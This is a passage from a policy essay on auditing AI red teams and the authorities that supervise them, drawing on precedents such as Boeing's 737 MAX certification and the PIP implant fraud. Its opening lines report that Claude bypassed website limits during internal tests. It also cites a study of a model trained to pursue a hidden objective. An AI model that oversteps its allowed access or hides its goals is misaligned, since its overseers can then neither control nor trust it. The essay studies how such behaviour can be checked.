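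Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal effect. However, submitting a form takes no hacking skill, so a model could do it during a test of ordinary office work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Testers who still need websites can build imitations, but a model may recognise them as part of a test.

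## Who checks the red team

A red team can prove that it broke a model's safeguards by repeating the attack, but if it reports no serious gap, it can't prove that it looked hard enough. If a model's release depends on such a report, somebody has to check the team.

A red team must be checked for honesty, competence and discretion. An honest team reports what it did and everything important it found. A competent team finds what other good teams would have found in the same time. A discreet team keeps working attacks and the developer's secrets from leaking. A team can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, the auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure smoke but reported false readings, and an honest virologist might never get past a chatbot's filters.

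| Quality | How a team can fail | Who can check | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | It hides a finding, invents one or exaggerates its hours | The authority | Compare the report with the developer's logs; repeat some tests |
| Competence | It misses a gap that a better team would have found | The authority or a second team | Plant known flaws; compare reports with later incidents |
| Discretion | It leaks a working attack or a trade secret | The developer, then somebody neutral | Study access logs; give each tester a slightly different marked copy of sensitive documents |

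The developer has logs of every request the team sent, so it could easily expose a team that claimed 200 hours and worked 20. But it has little reason to complain about a team that left out an embarrassing finding, so the authority needs the logs too. The developer will usually be the first to notice a leak. But it could also accuse a strict team of leaking to get rid of it, so somebody else should decide whether the accusation is true.

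### Four practical checks

The first check is to keep full records. The team would write down the prompt, model version, reply and score for every attempt, including failed ones. It should also record how many times it tried each prompt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A jailbreak that works 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so a checker who stopped after five tries might wrongly accuse the team of making it up.

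AI testers already keep many of these records, but in no common form. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is using a standard called AEF-1 to document the conditions of a new project at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Illinois's SB 315 requires audit reports to name the people involved, describe the methods and carry the lead auditor's signature. That rule covers compliance audits, so red teams would not have to follow it.

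Keeping good records can conflict with discretion. Security advisers recommend that a red team destroy its data after the test, but then nobody can check the team. The authority could solve this by keeping the only copy of the data.

The second check is to plant flaws in the copy of the model that the team attacks, so that the team is tested during the work itself as well as in an entrance test. If the team finds eight out of ten, its detection rate is about 80%, though with so few flaws the true rate could be from 44% to 97%. The developer would have to help by retraining a copy or weakening one of its filters, and keep the planted flaws out of the released version.

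Researchers have shown that planting a flaw in a model can work as a test of the teams that examine it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could question the model but could not examine its weights or training data, did not. A team may therefore fail because it lacks access rather than skill. No authority appears to use planted flaws to check outside teams before a release.

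The third check is to have a second team repeat a random sample of the first team's tests. If the first team invented 10% of its 300 entries, a second team that repeated 30 of them would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one invented entry. Catching lies this way takes little work, but it doesn't reveal attacks the first team didn't think of, so the second team would also need time to try its own.

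OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports Anthropic's view that no single team can explore every useful idea for a test. The exercise gave each company's models a second look, but it didn't check whether an earlier team had done its job. Routinely repeating an outside team's tests is still only a proposal in AI.

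The fourth check is to compare a team's reports with what goes wrong later. With a full record, an authority could find out whether the testers of Fable 5 had missed the jailbreak that came to light this summer. Developers also publish some incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. An authority could compare each report with the same model's pre-release tests, but nobody seems to do this systematically.

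One missed danger doesn't show that a team is incompetent. A team that finds 85% of serious gaps would still miss three, on average, across 20 models with one gap each. Judging a team by what it missed also works much better for jailbreaks and cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because a biology team could do poor work for years before anyone tried to use what it had missed.

### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

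A reader also needs to know how far a team relied on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. The paper is about audits of whole companies, in which outsiders with deep access verify a developer's claims about safety and security, but the levels would also suit reports on a single model.

Level 1 is the best of current practice. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes it as limited outside testing with restricted access. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could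 rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The levels measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Including them in a system card would make it easier to interpret, since readers would know that testers in a level 1 audit had taken a lot on trust. Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to come with conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. A weak team's audit could still be given a high level, because a developer can give excellent access to people who don't know how to use it.

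For that reason the paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. In its 2023 inspections, the board's staff found at least one serious deficiency in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The board picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The accountants were qualified, and their mistakes came to light because the board's staff reviewed their work.

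Inspecting AI testers need not take much staff time. If there were ten testing organisations, and two inspectors spent two weeks a year on each, the work would take 40 person-weeks a year, or about one full-time job. Finding inspectors who understand the work and don't belong to a rival team is harder.

The people behind the proposal have interests in it. Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, including from the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. The paper's co-authors include staff of the AI Underwriting Company, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The last three would get more work if audits became common, but they would also face inspections.

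### What a team may publish

Public reports let other experts check a team's work, and publication rights determine how much those experts can see. Anthropic set out its own view of these rights in a policy framework in June 2026. Under a law based on it, each developer would regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, who would have three main duties:

1. have no financial interest in the developer;
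2. keep people with major conflicts of interest off the review;
3. not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as trade secrets, national security matters or a model's architecture, cost or size.

In return, the developer would give the evaluator the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would publish a review covering the quality of the developer's analysis, any disagreement about the level of risk, and whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate and important. Apart from the duty of confidentiality, it could generally publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct.

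Letting the evaluator judge the redactions is a very good idea, because readers who can't see a missing passage can at least learn whether it matters. The rules on conflicts of interest are weaker. The passage the committee quotes from the framework does not define a "major" conflict, and a ban on financial interests might not cover an evaluator's hope of another contract. The ban on keeping confidential information would also make it hard to check the evaluator's work later, unless the developer or the authority kept the records.

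Current agreements give developers more control. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced pilot projects with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These projects mostly examine training and internal safeguards, but the same terms could apply to a red team before a release. Two of the organisations have published theirs:

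| Terms | What OpenAI can keep out of the report | What the team can still tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce, six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models used only inside OpenAI | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and whether this affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research, four months | Confidential information; anything learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Which questions it could not assess, when OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how redactions affected its conclusions |

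Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's condition that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats its right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the deal.

That right is of limited help. Suppose Apollo reports that it found no sign of a model working against its developers, but adds that a redaction weakens the evidence. Readers would know to be careful, but they still couldn't tell whether the team had read 50 transcripts or 50,000, or whether another expert would have read them differently. Such secrecy protects the developer and can also protect a careless team from criticism.

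The restriction on internal models is more serious. Transluce will have access to at least one, which may be more capable than any model on sale, but the public will learn nothing of what Transluce finds in it. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI describes the committee as independent, and it could act on the findings, but it is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

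Companies had similar control over an earlier METR exercise. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could use in the public one. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before outsiders publish them. A delay is reasonable for a working jailbreak, as long as it has a fixed end. Software researchers commonly allow 90 days.

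An authority could reduce these problems by receiving every report before the developer edits it. The public version could still give the hours worked, the number of attempts and the number of successes at each level of severity. Those figures would rarely help an attacker, and other experts could use them to judge whether the team had made a serious effort.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside teams also depend on the developer's staff to explain the data and point out what is missing. This became a public issue when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

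OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

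The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its rules as the work went on. They say Korbak tried to follow the policies that existed at each point.

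The other two cases were different. Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to ensure that models can still be monitored. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

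Outsiders don't have enough evidence to conclude that OpenAI punished Korbak for helping METR or that he broke the rules. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more sensitive information or violating its former employees' privacy. The researchers have an obvious interest in their own version, and nothing in writing confirms what OpenAI told Korbak.

Whoever is right, employees who deal with outside teams now have a reason to be more careful. If Korbak's account is true, a company can dismiss somebody for doing this work in a way it later dislikes. If OpenAI's is true, an experienced employee still misjudged what he could share, and his colleagues may respond by sharing less. Either way, the outside team gets less information without the developer having to refuse it anything. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety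 organisations, which would help employees even if OpenAI's decision was justified.

The letter also raised the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened. METR is one of the four organisations in the November pilot, and OpenAI says it intends to conduct two assessments with it. But access to OpenAI's staff is limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

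Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

A law could make testers less dependent on one person's goodwill. It could require the developer to name two contacts in advance, give them written rules on what they may share, and tell the authority if it removes either contact during a test. The authority could then interview that contact. The developer could still dismiss an employee for real misconduct.

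### Boeing's delegates and the French implants

The problem of checkers who depend on the companies they check is much older than AI. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work because it lacks the staff to do it all. From 2009, the Boeing employees who did this work reported to Boeing managers instead of directly to the FAA.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. It was originally designed to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and to move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let it act on a single sensor's reading. When the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, key FAA officials did not understand how much the software had changed. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

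A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew this and did not tell the agency. In an internal survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. These employees had the technical skill, but the FAA was relying on them to report problems that could hurt their employer.

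Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each of these employees individually, and the law forbids their managers to interfere with their work. An AI authority that relied on a developer's own red team would need similar protections from the start. The authority would also need to be told about every important change to a model after the first tests, because the FAA's officials were in effect judging an old version of the software.

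The second case involved an outside checker. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants throughout Europe and beyond. Under European rules, a private certifier had to approve its quality system, and PIP used the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced every one in advance. It did not test the implants or examine the company's purchasing records. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and it hid the evidence before the inspectors came.

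French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures. By then at least 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that certifiers like TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to act on evidence that a product might break the rules. So TÜV could follow the usual procedure for ten years and miss a fraud that it might have found by checking the purchasing records.

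The European Union now requires surprise inspections at least once every five years, with tests of sample products. Experts from other member states also help assess the certifiers. An AI authority could run similar surprise checks after a launch by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names and repeating some of the red team's attacks. If the public product behaved much worse than the version the team had tested, the developer would have to explain why.

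The FAA and the French authorities had both delegated the detailed work and had official paperwork showing that it had been done, but they lacked regular evidence of their own. An authority that never repeats a test itself will know little more about a model than the developer and the team choose to tell it.

### Who checks the authority

An authority can also fail by approving a dangerous model, blocking a safe one for political reasons, or keeping an incompetent team because replacing it would be embarrassing.

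Courts can overturn some of these decisions on appeal, but they are much better at correcting harsh decisions than lax ones. A developer whose model is blocked knows about the decision, loses money and can afford lawyers. People who might later be harmed by a wrongly approved model have no reason to sue yet and probably couldn't get the evidence. An authority that worried only about lawsuits would therefore tend to approve too many models. The law could reduce this bias by requiring the authority to publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and by letting outside experts petition for a new test.

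The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 813 did not say whether its planned standards commission would have to follow the state's usual procedures for public comment, evidence and judicial review. The advocacy group Encode objected that the governor would appoint too many of the commission's members, and a legislative committee agreed to give each house of the legislature one appointment. The final law dropped the commission, but the state agency that now picks the verifiers needs the same kind of supervision.

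Legislatures can demand documents, question officials under oath and change an authority's budget. The House committee used these powers to obtain the Boeing survey, but only after the crashes. Individual members have less power. Budd and Khanna wrote letters about the reported suppression of CAISI's evaluations, but a letter does not oblige anyone to answer. The Commerce Department's inspector general could also examine the centre's work, including reports of White House influence, without waiting for a disaster. A president can dismiss inspectors general, so that office should not be the only check.

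Public reports let outsiders judge the authority. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI publish periodic summaries of audit findings. Summaries help, but an average can hide one bad team or one approval that officials pushed through. The authority should also publish how often it rejected a team's advice, how many tests it repeated, how many planted flaws each team found, and how many approved models later caused a serious incident. If its teams found only 20 of 60 planted flaws in a year, readers would have good reason to doubt its approvals. The authority could publish all these figures without revealing any working attacks.
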